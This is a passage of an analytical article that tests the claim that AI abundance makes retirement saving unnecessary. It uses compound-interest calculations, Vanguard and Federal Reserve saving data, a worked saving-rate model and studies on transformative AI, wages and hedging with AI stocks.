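Jenkin warned in his Fox News piece that someone who stops saving at 40 and waits a decade for AI to provide for them could lose "hundreds of thousands of dollars" by retirement. Few people could save that much quickly. Jenkin called his estimate simple maths but didn't show his working.

### Ten missed years

Suppose a worker and her employer together pay C dollars into her retirement account at the end of each year for n years. The account earns a real return of r, and she then leaves the money alone for another m years. She ends up with:

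C × [(1 + r)ⁿ − 1] / r × (1 + r)ᵐ

The part of the formula before the last bracket gives the balance when the payments stop, and the last bracket gives the growth from then until retirement. If a saver puts in $10,000 a year between the ages of 40 and 50 and earns a real return of 5 per cent, she has about $126,000 at 50 and $288,000 at 67. The first $10,000 grows for 26 years to about $35,600, while the last grows for only 17 years to $22,900.

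Jenkin is therefore right about this saver. Stopping would cost her $436,000 at 7 per cent, roughly what American shares have returned after inflation over the long run, and $189,000 at a cautious 3 per cent. These sums are in today's money. Jenkin doesn't say whether his are. If prices and her payments both rose by 2.5 per cent a year over the 27 years, the $288,000 would appear on her statement as about $561,000.

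His claim is wrong for someone who saves much less. At $3,000 a year and a 5 per cent annual return, ten missed years cost about $86,000. The loss reaches $200,000 only for someone who would have saved about $6,900 a year. *How America Saves*, published in June 2026 by Vanguard, is a good guide to who saves that much. Vanguard is a fund manager that runs workplace retirement plans with 4.6 million accounts. The next table applies the report's average contribution rates for 2025, including employer contributions, to four salaries.

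| Salary | Average rate for that pay band | Paid in each year | Lost by 67 at 5% | Lost by 67 at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 9.6% | $3,840 | $111,000 | $168,000 |
| $60,000 | 10.8% | $6,480 | $187,000 | $283,000 |
| $90,000 | 12.0% | $10,800 | $311,000 | $471,000 |
| $120,000 | 13.2% | $15,840 | $457,000 | $691,000 |

The median saver in Vanguard's plans earns $90,000, so "hundreds of thousands" is a fair estimate for a typical member of a workplace plan, but too high for many people on lower pay. The table also slightly overstates the loss for some workers, because nearly half of the plans include employer contributions that don't depend on what the worker pays in.

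Jenkin's example was a ten-year pause in saving. A 40-year-old who would otherwise save $10,000 a year would have about $36,000 less at 67 after stopping for one year, and about $465,000 less after stopping until 2046, the latest date in Musk's range.

### The employer's money

A saver who stops contributing also loses her employer's match, which is paid on top of her salary. For the worker on $60,000 in the earlier examples, the match is $1,800 a year. Ten years of matching contributions from age 40 would have grown to about $52,000 by age 67, on top of $104,000 from her own contributions of $3,600 a year.

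The saver's employer uses a 50 per cent formula that is the most common in Vanguard's plans, though only 12 per cent of the plans with a match use it. Another 9 per cent match the first 6 per cent of pay in full. If she stopped saving in one of those plans, she would lose $3,600 a year, or $104,000 by the time she retired.

Many savers would lose some of the employer match even if they only cut back. The median worker in these plans contributes 6.6 per cent of salary, and the median plan requires 6 per cent for the full match. A worker at both medians would lose part of the match if she cut her contributions by more than about a tenth.

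### Catching up after 50

Someone who stopped at 40 can start again at 50. To replace the missing $288,000 by 67 at a 5 per cent return, she has to save about $11,200 a year on top of the usual $10,000. The extra saving comes to $190,000 over 17 years, to make up for the $100,000 that she and her employer didn't pay in during her forties.

The worker on $60,000 does even worse, because her employer doesn't match contributions above 6 per cent of pay. She kept $36,000 of her own money by stopping. To replace the $156,000 it would have become with the match, she would have to save about $6,000 a year, or $102,000 in all. Anyone who waits until 60 to replace $10,000 a year would have to save an extra $57,000 in each of the seven years left.

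Vanguard's figures suggest that few people save this much extra. An additional $11,200 is more than 12 per cent of a $90,000 salary, but total contributions are only about two percentage points higher among savers aged 55 to 64, who average 13.7 per cent of pay, than among those aged 35 to 44, who average 11.8 per cent.

Tax law also limits how much people can put into these accounts each year, and they can't carry unused allowance forward. From age 50 they get a higher limit, meant to help them catch up. The next table combines figures from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) and Newsroom America's *IRS Raises 401(k) Contribution Limit to $25,500 for 2027* (2026). It covers only workers' own contributions, so any employer match is extra.

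| Account and age | Limit in 2026 | Limit in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 401(k), under 50 | $24,500 | $25,500 |
| 401(k), 50 and over | $32,500 | $34,000 |
| 401(k), 60 to 63 | $35,750 | $37,250 |
| IRA, under 50 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| IRA, 50 and over | $8,600 | $8,600 |

These limits don't constrain most people with a 401(k). The woman who needs to save $21,200 a year after 50 could do so legally, if she could afford it. Only 14 per cent of savers in Vanguard's plans reached the basic limit in 2025, and most of those who did were well paid.

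Contribution limits are a bigger problem for a saver who has only an IRA, and about 30 per cent of private-sector workers have no access to a plan like a 401(k). If she skips $7,500 a year for ten years, she needs to save about $8,400 a year extra from age 50 to catch up, but the IRA limit rises by only $1,100 at that age. She would have to save the rest in an ordinary account and pay tax on its dividends and gains.

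That tax is a much smaller loss than not saving. If it reduced a 5 per cent return by half a percentage point, $10,000 saved each year from age 40 to 50 would grow to about $260,000 by 67 instead of $288,000. A person who distrusts retirement accounts but invests the same money elsewhere loses the employer match but keeps most of the other benefit.

### Two ways to be wrong

Jenkin wrote that if abundance comes, a saver will enter it "with real assets and not real anxiety". Ray told GOBankingRates that saving isn't a bet against technology. Both men are pointing out that someone who saved needlessly still has the money, while someone who wrongly stopped can't go back and save.

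People who save unnecessarily also lose something. If Musk is right, the woman in the $10,000 example has gone without things in her forties and has $288,000 she doesn't need. She can spend it if money still buys a house by the sea or a flat near her grandchildren. If money has disappeared, as Musk sometimes predicts, her "real assets" are worthless and she would have done better to spend the money on holidays. Jenkin says that money will "always" buy choices, but this assumes that money will still be useful, which Musk denies.

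The opposite mistake is usually worse. A common guideline is for retirees to withdraw 4 per cent of their savings in the first year and then raise the amount with inflation. By that rule, the missing $288,000 would have provided about $11,500 a year. If she has no savings at 40, saves nothing for ten years, and then saves $10,000 a year from 50 to 67, she ends up with about $258,000. Those 17 years of saving produce less than the ten missed years would have. With the average Social Security pension, she has about $35,500 a year to live on instead of $47,000, a quarter less for the rest of her life.

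She also has fewer ways to correct her mistake than someone who has saved too much, who can stop saving at 50 or 55, spend more, and withdraw Roth IRA contributions, though not their growth, without tax or penalty at any age. If she finds at 60 that she has saved too little, she can spend less or work longer. Working longer is usually a good remedy, but she may not find a job if AI has taken over office work before it has made retirement cheap.

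This asymmetry is a strong reason not to stop saving completely. But how much a saver should set aside also depends on how likely Musk is to be right and how much the money would help her now.

### What the money could do now

Jenkin counts what the 40-year-old would lose at 67 but leaves out what she could have bought with the money before then. Savers have to wait for compound growth, and waiting is much harder for some people than for others. A well-paid lawyer who saves $10,000 may take one fewer holiday, while a cleaner on $25,000 who saves 6 per cent of her pay has to find $125 a month.

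Many households have no financial margin. In an October 2025 survey reported in the Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments*, 12 per cent of adults said they couldn't pay an unexpected $400 bill by any means. Only 15 per cent of non-retired people with family incomes below $25,000 had a retirement account, compared with 89 per cent of those with family incomes of $100,000 or more.

If the cleaner has the common 50 per cent match and stops saving for ten years from the age of 40, she loses about $65,000 by 67, or $2,600 a year in retirement. That money is worth having, and the match reduces what she has to contribute to get it. But if she has to put groceries on a credit card to find the $125, a debt growing at 20 per cent a year overtakes the matched savings in under four years. Social Security also replaces a larger share of her wages than of the lawyer's. Vanguard, which has a business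 interest in people saving, considers a total of 9 per cent of pay enough for people earning less than $50,000, compared with 15 per cent for those earning more than $100,000.

Poor health can also weaken the case for saving. Roughly one in six Americans aged 40 dies before 67, and the risk is much higher for someone with serious heart disease. Her family would inherit the account, but she might reasonably prefer to save less and work fewer hours now. Among people who haven't retired, 34 per cent of those with a disability have a retirement account, compared with 67 per cent of those without a disability. The Federal Reserve points out that some disabled people have another reason not to save, because they can lose certain benefits if they own too much. Supplemental Security Income, for example, has long had an asset limit of $2,000 for a single person.

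Some people have good reasons to save little or nothing this year. Those reasons don't depend on Musk's advice, and none of them applies to a healthy 40-year-old earning $90,000.

### Does Musk's wealth matter?

Juhle told GOBankingRates that it is easy for someone worth almost $800 billion to make such a statement. Jenkin wrote that people with generational wealth find it easy to talk about a future where money doesn't matter. According to Terzo, Bloomberg had put Musk's fortune at $924 billion by October.

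Musk's fortune does not make his forecast any more or less likely to come true, but it means that he bears none of the loss if he is wrong. He could lose 99.9 per cent of his money and still have $924 million, while a listener who lost $288,000 might have to sell her home.

Musk's wealth removes one of the usual ways to judge whether an adviser believes his own advice. A 45-year-old engineer who stopped paying into her 401(k) because she expected abundance would be risking her own retirement, but Musk can't take that risk because he doesn't need to save, whatever happens. Some critics ask why he keeps his fortune if money will soon be irrelevant. Most of it is shares that give him control of his companies, so he would have reason to keep them even if he were certain of abundance.

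Juhle's better argument, in the same answer, was that betting on Musk's idea means "countering our entire historical experience". Steam, electricity and computers all made countries richer, and old people still needed money afterwards. Musk could reply that the comparison is imperfect because none of those inventions could do nearly all human work. Even so, this history is a good reason to ask for more evidence than a forecast before giving up a pension pot.

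### What households have saved

The harm from stopping depends heavily on what a person already has. The Federal Reserve's latest figures on family wealth, released in October, show that 54.9 per cent of families had a retirement account in 2025, and that the median value among those families was $106,000, up 11 per cent from 2022 (Revell, 2026, *Americans' retirement savings grow as more families participate in plans*).

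The averages are much higher, at $182,400 for families aged 35 to 44 and $670,200 for those aged 55 to 64 (FitzGerald, 2026, *Average Retirement Savings by Age, According to the Fed*). FitzGerald warns that these figures leave out families with no account, and that a few very large balances raise the average far above what most savers have.

Medians are a better guide to ordinary households, but they vary widely depending on who is counted. The last two rows of the next table come from a census data analysis reported in PLANADVISER, a trade publication.

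| Who is counted | Date | Median savings |
|---|---|---|
| Families with a retirement account | 2025 | $106,000 |
| Savers of all ages in Vanguard's plans | End of 2025 | $44,115 |
| Savers aged 35 to 44 in Vanguard's plans | End of 2025 | $46,919 |
| Workers with savings in a workplace plan | December 2022 | $40,000 |
| All workers, including those with none | December 2022 | $955 |

Vanguard's figures are lower than the Federal Reserve's partly because they cover only what a person has in one employer's plan. Someone who has changed jobs may have other accounts, and a family may include two savers. The $955 figure is low because it includes the many workers with nothing in such a plan. AARP, the lobby group for older Americans, found that one in five people aged 50 and over has no retirement savings, according to Moneywise.

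FitzGerald also cites Fidelity's guideline of having three times your salary saved by 40 and six times by 50. On a salary of $90,000, that means $270,000 at 40. A woman who reached that target and then stopped saving would still have about $1 million at 67, assuming a 5 per cent annual return. If she had only $46,919 at 40, the median for her age group at Vanguard, it would grow to about $175,000.

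The same ten-year break costs both women $288,000. Leaving aside anything they save after 50, the first loses 22 per cent of what she would otherwise have had, and the second loses 62 per cent. Musk's advice is therefore most dangerous for people who are already behind. Only 35 per cent of people who haven't retired told the Federal Reserve that their retirement saving was on track.

Not everyone is catching up, either. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) shows that median family income rose 7 per cent after inflation, but also that a growing group of families seem to be under financial stress.

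### Have people stopped saving?

Jenkin thought the most dangerous part of Musk's message was that it "encourages people to delay action". In Moneywise, Caplan-Fisher feared that people would take it as permission to put off saving or skip the employer match, and she was especially worried about young workers. Neither mentions anyone who has done so.

The household figures don't show such a delay either, but they can't test for one because they predate Musk's advice, which he gave on the podcast in January 2026. In the October 2025 survey, 8 per cent of people who hadn't retired said they had cut their regular contributions in the past year, the same as in 2024. Vanguard's figures, which stop at the end of 2025, show that 45 per cent of savers raised their contribution rate that year.

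The earlier data are a little reassuring. The share of families with a retirement account rose between 2022 and 2025, when ChatGPT became famous and Musk began promising a universal high income. But it might have risen faster without the talk of AI.

The advisers' fear is plausible, because people seem to save less when they doubt they will need the money later. In 1986 the economist Joel Slemrod reported that Americans saved less in years when nuclear war seemed more likely. Many other things affect a country's saving rate, so this evidence is only suggestive. A later study he wrote with the political scientist Bruce Russett found a similar link in individuals' survey answers.

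Vanguard reports that 61 per cent of its plans enrol new workers automatically, and most of those plans also raise workers' contributions every year. A worker in such a plan who hears Musk's advice and does nothing will keep saving. In other plans, workers must sign up before they save anything. Among eligible workers under 25, including those who contribute nothing, total contributions average 9.5 per cent of pay in plans with automatic enrolment and 2.3 per cent in the others.

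If Musk's advice has had an effect, it is therefore more likely to be on people who have not started saving than on those who already save. That would include young workers in voluntary plans, as Caplan-Fisher feared, and freelancers who have put off opening an IRA. Surveys that ask savers whether they have cut their contributions would miss these people.

Vanguard's next yearly report should be the first to cover a year in which savers had heard Musk's advice. A fall in saving would be hard to attribute to him, because prices rose faster in 2026 and people who lose their jobs save less. In the October 2025 survey, 15 per cent of those who had been laid off had cut their contributions, compared with 7 per cent of everyone else. Researchers would have to ask people what they expect from AI, as well as how much they save, to separate Musk's influence from that of tight budgets.

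## How much to save when the future is uncertain

Most savers can adjust their contributions without stopping them altogether. Someone who saves 10 per cent of her pay could cut that to 8 per cent or raise it to 12. The right amount depends on which futures she thinks are likely and how much the money would help her in each.

### Four futures

In the column carried by Advisor Perspectives, Schrager describes four futures. In the first, AI raises productivity as railways, the telegraph and electricity did. Those inventions transformed daily life, but their effects spread slowly. She puts growth between 1850 and 1929 at just under 2 per cent a year, which is about right for output per person; the whole economy grew faster because the population was also growing. In this future, share prices would keep rising, but probably not by enough to make up for how little Americans save.

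In the second scenario, AI can invent things itself, unlike any earlier invention, and productivity rises in every industry. People live longer and human carers probably earn more, so retirement still costs money. Share prices rise, and faster growth brings in more tax, which gives the government its best chance of paying its debts without cutting benefits.

In the third future, AI is a useful tool that does little for productivity at first, as she thinks the internet was. The data centres don't pay for themselves, the stock market falls and takes years to recover, and the government has less tax revenue for pensions. She says the need to save is obvious in this case. In the last future, AI kills everyone, so Musk is right that retirement savings don't matter. She considers this far less likely than the others and says it shouldn't dictate anyone's plans. She expects something between the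 first and second futures.

Her conclusion that people need to save even if "the best possible future materializes" is too strong. Her best future is much less generous than Musk's, because nobody in it receives a universal high income and care still takes human labour. If robots cut prices as far as in the earlier household budget, one average pension would cover an average older household's bills. A person living in that future could manage without savings, though it is reasonable to call that future unlikely.

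Schrager makes a good case that people should still save something, but her own assumptions imply that they can save less if AI goes well. Suppose a 37-year-old wants $500,000 by the age of 67. At a real return of 5 per cent she has to save about $7,500 a year, but at 8 per cent she has to save only $4,400. If she needed 25 per cent more money because she would live longer, she would still have to save only $5,500 a year at the higher return.

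She also gives no odds, and they matter for the catastrophe as well. A one-in-ten chance of disaster shouldn't decide a retirement plan, but it means a one-in-ten chance that the saver never gets to spend the money.

### The case for spending more now

An extra $1,000 does more for someone living on $30,000 a year than for someone living on $300,000. People therefore gain by moving money from their richer years to their poorer ones, which economists call consumption smoothing. Medical students do this when they borrow against their future salaries, and workers do it when they save for retirement.

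If Musk is right, people will be richer in retirement than they are now. A 40-year-old who lives on $50,000 a year and saves for a retirement in which she could have $300,000 worth of goods a year anyway is moving money from when she is poorer to when she will be richer. She could use that money now to pay for childcare, or to work fewer hours while her parents are alive. This is a better argument for saving less than any Musk has offered, because it works even if money keeps its value, as long as she expects a comfortable retirement without her savings.

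In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025), an economist at New York University, simulated an economy in which every household expects transformative AI but nobody knows when it will arrive. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a version where all households share equally in what AI earns, their saving is negative for the first 5 to 12 years, meaning they spend more than the economy produces by running down its stock of buildings and machines. Maresca notes that the result depends on how strongly people prefer steady spending, and that with a weaker preference they might save more instead.

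Real households could not copy the simulated ones for long. A bank will lend against a doctor's future salary, but not against a universal high income that no government has promised. Ordinary people can at most save less, and how much less depends on how likely they think the rich retirement is.

### A rule of thumb

Denkenberger (2025) proposed a simple way to take that chance into account in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a post on a forum for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. He is an engineer who studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Under his rule, the saver estimates the chance that transformative AI will *not* arrive before she retires, and saves that fraction of what she would otherwise save. Someone who would normally save 12 per cent of her pay, and who sees a 25 per cent chance that transformative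 AI arrives before she retires, would save three-quarters of that, or 9 per cent.

Denkenberger called his post, *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, an unpolished draft. He had started on a more complicated model, and his first calculations suggested that people might need somewhat more than the rule gives to be as sure as before of not running out of money. He also advised saving more than the rule gives if an employer offers a generous match. He gave the same advice to people who expect AI to take their job soon, though he suspected that being ready to change careers would help them more than savings would.

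He disagrees with people who would spend the spare money on things they have always wanted to do. He argues that those things will become easier and cheaper if AI turns out well, so he suggests giving the money to good causes now. He has a point about a trip to Japan, which can wait until 2045, but a child's early years can't be postponed.

The rule is rough, but its bigger weakness is that it treats every future with transformative AI as one in which savings are unnecessary. Denkenberger himself says there may be no basic income, or that it may be too small. The relevant probability for a saver is the chance that her savings won't matter, which is lower than the chance that AI transforms the economy. So although forecasters have recently moved towards earlier dates for powerful AI, it doesn't directly follow that people should save less.

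### A worked example

A simple model shows why the rule works fairly well and where it fails. In the model, a woman works for half her life and is retired for the other half. She earns 1 while she works, saves a share s and spends the rest, 1 − s. Her savings double before she retires and a pension pays her 0.4, so she can spend 2s + 0.4 in retirement. With probability p, her savings will not matter, either because everyone has all they need or because a catastrophe has left nothing to buy. She has to choose s before she knows whether her savings will matter.

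Economists often measure wellbeing by the logarithm of spending, written ln. On this scale every doubling adds the same amount, so going from $20,000 a year to $40,000 helps as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000. Her expected wellbeing over both periods is:

ln(1 − s) + (1 − p) × ln(2s + 0.4) + p × K

The first term covers her working life, and the second covers a retirement in which she needs her savings, weighted by the chance of that happening. K is her wellbeing if savings don't matter. It is the same however much she saves, so it doesn't affect her choice.

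She has found the best rate when saving a little more would cost her exactly as much as it brings. On a logarithmic scale, an extra dollar is worth 1 divided by what the person already spends. Saving a dollar therefore costs her 1/(1 − s) while she works. It gives her two dollars in retirement, each worth 1/(2s + 0.4), but they help her only with probability 1 − p. Setting the cost equal to the expected benefit gives:

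1/(1 − s) = 2(1 − p) / (2s + 0.4)

Multiplying both sides out gives 2s + 0.4 = 2(1 − p)(1 − s). Collecting the terms in s then gives the answer:

s = (2(1 − p) − 0.4) / (2(2 − p))

If she is certain to need her savings, p is 0 and she saves 1.6/4, or 40 per cent. She spends 0.6 while working and 1.2 in retirement, because her savings double if she waits to spend them. If p is 0.5, she saves 0.6/3, or 20 per cent, and spends 0.8 in each period. If p is 0.8, the top of the fraction is zero and she saves nothing. Above that, the formula gives a negative number, which means she would like to borrow against her pension.

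The next table compares the example with Denkenberger's rule. The last column adds a 50 per cent employer match, so each dollar she saves becomes three dollars instead of two.

| Chance that savings won't matter | Best saving rate | Rule of thumb | Best rate with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40% | 43% |
| 20% | 33% | 32% | 37% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| 80% | 0% | 8% | 6% |
| 90% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

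These rates illustrate how the best savings rate falls as abundance becomes more likely. A modest chance of abundance justifies a modest cut, and an even chance justifies saving about half as much. The rates themselves are not advice. They are far above what most people need, partly because retirement in the example lasts as long as work.

A saver may already be saving at the reduced rate. The average saver on $120,000 puts aside 13.2 per cent of pay, less than the 15 per cent that Vanguard considers enough. Scaled to the example, that is the rate for someone who sees a 15 per cent chance that her savings won't matter. Most people who save too little aren't doing it because of AI, but they have no room to save even less unless they put that chance above 15 per cent.

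### How sure would someone have to be to save nothing?

In the example, saving stops when the chance that savings will be useless reaches 80 per cent, which is about the chance Musk gives of a great future. Someone who shared his estimate, and was sure that this future would arrive in time and make money useless, would be right to follow his advice. Any doubt about either condition lowers the chance below the point where saving stops.

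She can stop saving before she is certain only because she has a pension. Without one, the best rate would be (1 − p)/(2 − p), which is 17 per cent at p = 0.8 and reaches zero only when p is 1. That rate is higher than the rule of thumb at every probability between 0 and 1, which supports Denkenberger's suspicion that people need to save somewhat more than his rule gives.

If p stays at 80 per cent but 1 of the remaining 20 percentage points goes to a future with no pension, the best saving rate rises from zero to 4 per cent. This is partly because the logarithm makes having nothing to spend infinitely bad, whereas a real person would have family or charity to turn to. Still, few people would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of destitution to spend slightly more at 40.

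The best saving rate also depends on whether abundance makes money useless or gives people plenty of it, and Musk has predicted both. If the woman knew that she would receive an income of 2 in retirement, twice her working pay, she would save nothing, although every dollar saved would still become two. If she thought that income and the ordinary pension were equally likely, her best rate would be 29 per cent, compared with 20 per cent when she sees an even chance that savings will be useless. A chance of a high income is a weaker reason to cut back than an equal chance that savings will be useless, because savings still buy something for a person with a high income.

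The same distinction affects the rule of thumb. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure of transformative AI before she retires, but thinks savings would become irrelevant in only half of those cases. Under the rule, she would save 8 per cent. If her pension and returns are otherwise ordinary, p is 0.4 and she would save 25 per cent in the example, about three times as much.

### The case for saving more

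If transformative AI arrives and savings still matter, people may be worse off than they would be without it. Most people live on wages, and taxes on wages fund most of their pensions. If AI does the work, that income goes to whoever owns the AI. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, National Bureau of Economic Research) describes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages tend towards the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. In the model, labour's share of income approaches zero, even though people still have some part in the economy.

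That doesn't necessarily mean wages fall. If workers earn 60 of an economy's total income of 100, and total income rises to 1,000 while wages stay the same, their share drops to 6 per cent but they are no poorer. However, they get none of the growth unless they own assets or the government gives them a share, and they have to compete with the owners for land.

Splitting the probabilities differently brings this into the example. The woman still sees a 50 per cent chance that savings won't matter, but divides the other half equally between the ordinary future and one with no pension. The condition for the best rate becomes:

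1/(1 − s) = 0.25 × 2/(2s + 0.4) + 0.25 × 2/(2s)

This simplifies to 6s² − s − 0.2 = 0, and the solution is about 28 per cent instead of 20. If she saved only 20 per cent and the pension vanished, she would have 0.4 to live on, half of what she spent while working. At 28 per cent she would have 0.57.

Assuming the saver's pension vanishes completely is extreme, since payroll taxes would still cover most Social Security benefits after the trust fund runs out. If the bad future cuts her pension by a quarter, her best savings rate is about 22 per cent. The case for saving much more therefore depends on AI wiping out payroll tax revenue, or on the saver losing her wages before she retires.

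This doesn't depend on AI companies making investors rich. In the future without a pension, her best saving rate would be the same whether her savings doubled or grew tenfold. A higher return makes each dollar she saves earn more, but it also means she needs to save fewer dollars, and with logarithmic wellbeing the two effects cancel exactly. Her saving rises because of the loss of her other income.

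Standard theory predicts that workers who fear for their jobs will save more, which economists call precautionary saving. But the Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* found that workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the next year, after adjusting for income, age and other differences. The paper used surveys from December 2024 and December 2025, just before Musk's podcast appeared.

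The most likely reason is that many worried workers were short of money. People who said they could afford less in 2025 than in 2024 were also much more likely to expect to save less, and the effect was nearly twice as large among those who had both worries. The survey also defined saving as money that people neither spend nor invest, so some workers may have left out their 401(k) contributions. Still, the results suggest that the people with the best reason to save may be the least able to.

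### A race to own AI

The most extreme case for saving more comes from Maresca's main simulation. When transformative AI arrives, it replaces all human workers and raises productivity growth from 1.8 to 30 per cent a year. The total amount of labour stays the same, and each household gets a share of the AI workers based on its wealth at that time. The parameter λ (lambda) sets how much wealth counts. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share. If it is 1, a household with half the average wealth gets half the average share, and if it is 2, roughly a quarter.

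In this economy, each dollar saved now earns the normal return and may also give the household a larger share of all the wages that AI workers will ever earn. The second benefit grows with the chance that AI arrives next year and with λ. When λ is 1, households therefore save about 80 per cent of output at first. With the same settings, they would save about 29 per cent if they did not expect AI.

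Because the households start out identical and all save the same amount, none of them gets ahead. After years of spending less, they end up with the equal shares they would have had anyway. Interest rates rise because a household that lends its money gives up the chance of a larger share. The one-year rate starts at 10 or 16 per cent, depending on whose forecasts of AI's arrival the households believe, compared with 3 per cent when λ is 0.

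Maresca admits that a saving rate of 80 per cent is extreme and expects that real people would respond far less. Maresca also assumes that wealth brings control of AI, without specifying whether this happens through markets or politics. Someone who owns an index fund will receive a share of the companies' profits but no extra allotment of AI workers. But the race to save is self-defeating only if everyone joins in. The Boston Fed's worried workers expected to save less, so a person who saved more in a world like Maresca's would get ahead.

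Another reply is that the extra saving isn't wasted even if everybody does it, because it pays for data centres and power stations that bring AI's benefits sooner. Maresca's model can't account for this because it fixes both the amount of AI labour and the chance of AI arriving in any year. Maresca acknowledges both limits and leaves them to later research.

Edhan and Hellman (2026) address part of that problem in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*. They treat AI labour as something that investment can expand, like a stock of machines, and ask who pays for the expansion. At first, automation needs the savings of workers as well as those of the people who own the machines and AI, so displacing workers too fast can reduce the savings that fund it. Eventually, these owners may earn enough from their machines and AI to finance all further automation themselves, a point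 Edhan and Hellman call breakaway.

For example, suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners 40. Workers save 5 per cent of their income, or 3, and owners save 30 per cent, or 12. If continued automation costs 14 a year, the owners can't pay for it alone. Later, workers earn 40 and owners earn 60, so the owners save 18. If automation then costs 16, the owners can pay for it without the workers' savings.

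So the reply to Maresca is right only until breakaway, while ordinary people's savings can still speed up the arrival of the future they are preparing for. After that, their savings affect only who owns the result. Edhan and Hellman also find that investors who expect breakaway may start to rely less on workers' savings even while those savings are still useful to them. The model is purely theoretical and gives no date for breakaway, but it gives workers little reason to assume they can invest later on equally good terms.

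### What would protect a saver without wages or a pension?

She would need a hedge, an asset that makes money if she can no longer earn it by working. Shares in companies that profit from AI are the obvious candidate, because they should rise in the same future in which she loses her income.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) calculates how the hedge might work. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline and preface and had AI agents produce the rest. In the preface, Chen warns of minor mathematical errors, so the numbers are best read as an illustration. In the main case, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50 per cent but halves the typical household's share, leaving the household 25 per cent worse off. Dividends from AI companies become 3.2 times as large, while those from other companies rise by 20 per cent.

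Chen gives two reasons why the hedge is imperfect. Much of the gain goes to founders, early investors and companies that don't exist yet, and the public can't buy those stakes. The hedge is also expensive, because investors who fear the same thing bid up the price of the AI shares they can buy. In the model, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividends and other shares 13.3 times if the yearly chance of such a leap is 1 per cent and there is no risk of extinction.

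Most people with a 401(k) already have a good deal of money in AI-related companies. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, counts 41 such companies that make up 48.7 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies that many retirement funds track. His list follows a J.P. Morgan classification and includes eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment, so a narrower definition would give a lower figure. In April, investingLive's *AI stocks near 45% of S&P 500 weight, Goldman flags rising concentration* (2026) put the share at about 45 per cent.

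These funds add new AI companies at different speeds. Anthropic went public in mid-November and will join the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, on 21 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) gave 11 December as the expected date for it to enter the Russell 1000, which covers about a thousand large companies. One of the S&P 500's rules could keep the company out for at least 12 months, and a fund that follows that index may never own it, according to Terzo's *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)* (2026). A fund that covers the whole market is therefore a slightly better hedge than one that follows the S&P 500.

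Varghese also points out that if competing companies all use AI and cut their prices, customers get the benefit and investors may see little of it. This is less of a problem for savers because the lower prices also reduce their bills.

The hedge works less well for people whose jobs depend on the AI boom. An accountant who owns AI shares has some protection, because her shares should rise in value if AI software replaces her. But an electrician who wires data centres could lose his overtime and a large part of his 401(k) in the same year if the boom ends.

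Schrager's third future, in which AI disappoints, is the main danger for anyone relying on an index fund. If AI-related shares lost half their value and the rest of the S&P 500 didn't move, the index would fall by about 24 per cent. The rest might well fall too. The ten largest companies made up roughly 38 per cent of the index in July, about 10 percentage points more than the leading companies did in the dot-com era, according to Chase's *Economic outlook*. When that boom ended in 2000, the S&P 500 lost about half its value and took seven years to get back to its peak.

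A 35-year-old can tolerate such a crash because she keeps buying while shares are cheap, but a 63-year-old may have to sell shares at low prices to pay her rent. She can reduce this danger by keeping several years of spending in safer assets, though a rush to prepare for AI could lower the value of some of those too by raising interest rates. A bond that promises $1,000 in 30 years is worth $412 when the interest rate is 3 per cent and $33 when it is 12 per cent. The 30-year rate starts at about 12 per cent in Maresca's main simulation. Savings accounts and short-term bonds would hold their value much better. Owning a home would also protect her from rising rents.

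None of this helps someone with a small account much. The median saver aged 35 to 44 in Vanguard's plans has $46,919. If half of it were in AI companies whose shares became 3.2 times as valuable, and the other half rose by a fifth, she would gain about $56,000, less than a year's pay on a $60,000 salary. To replace her wage for decades with income from shares, she would need to own shares worth many times her salary before she loses her job to AI.

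Chen finds that taxes and transfers could do far more. In a scenario with a larger leap, the economy grows tenfold but the typical household keeps only a twentieth of its former share, so its consumption halves. If the government taxed the AI owners' consumption at 30 per cent and paid the money to households, those households would have 3.5 times what they had before the leap, even if more than a quarter of the money were wasted. A saver can't arrange such a transfer herself, and it depends on the same political decisions as Musk's universal high income.
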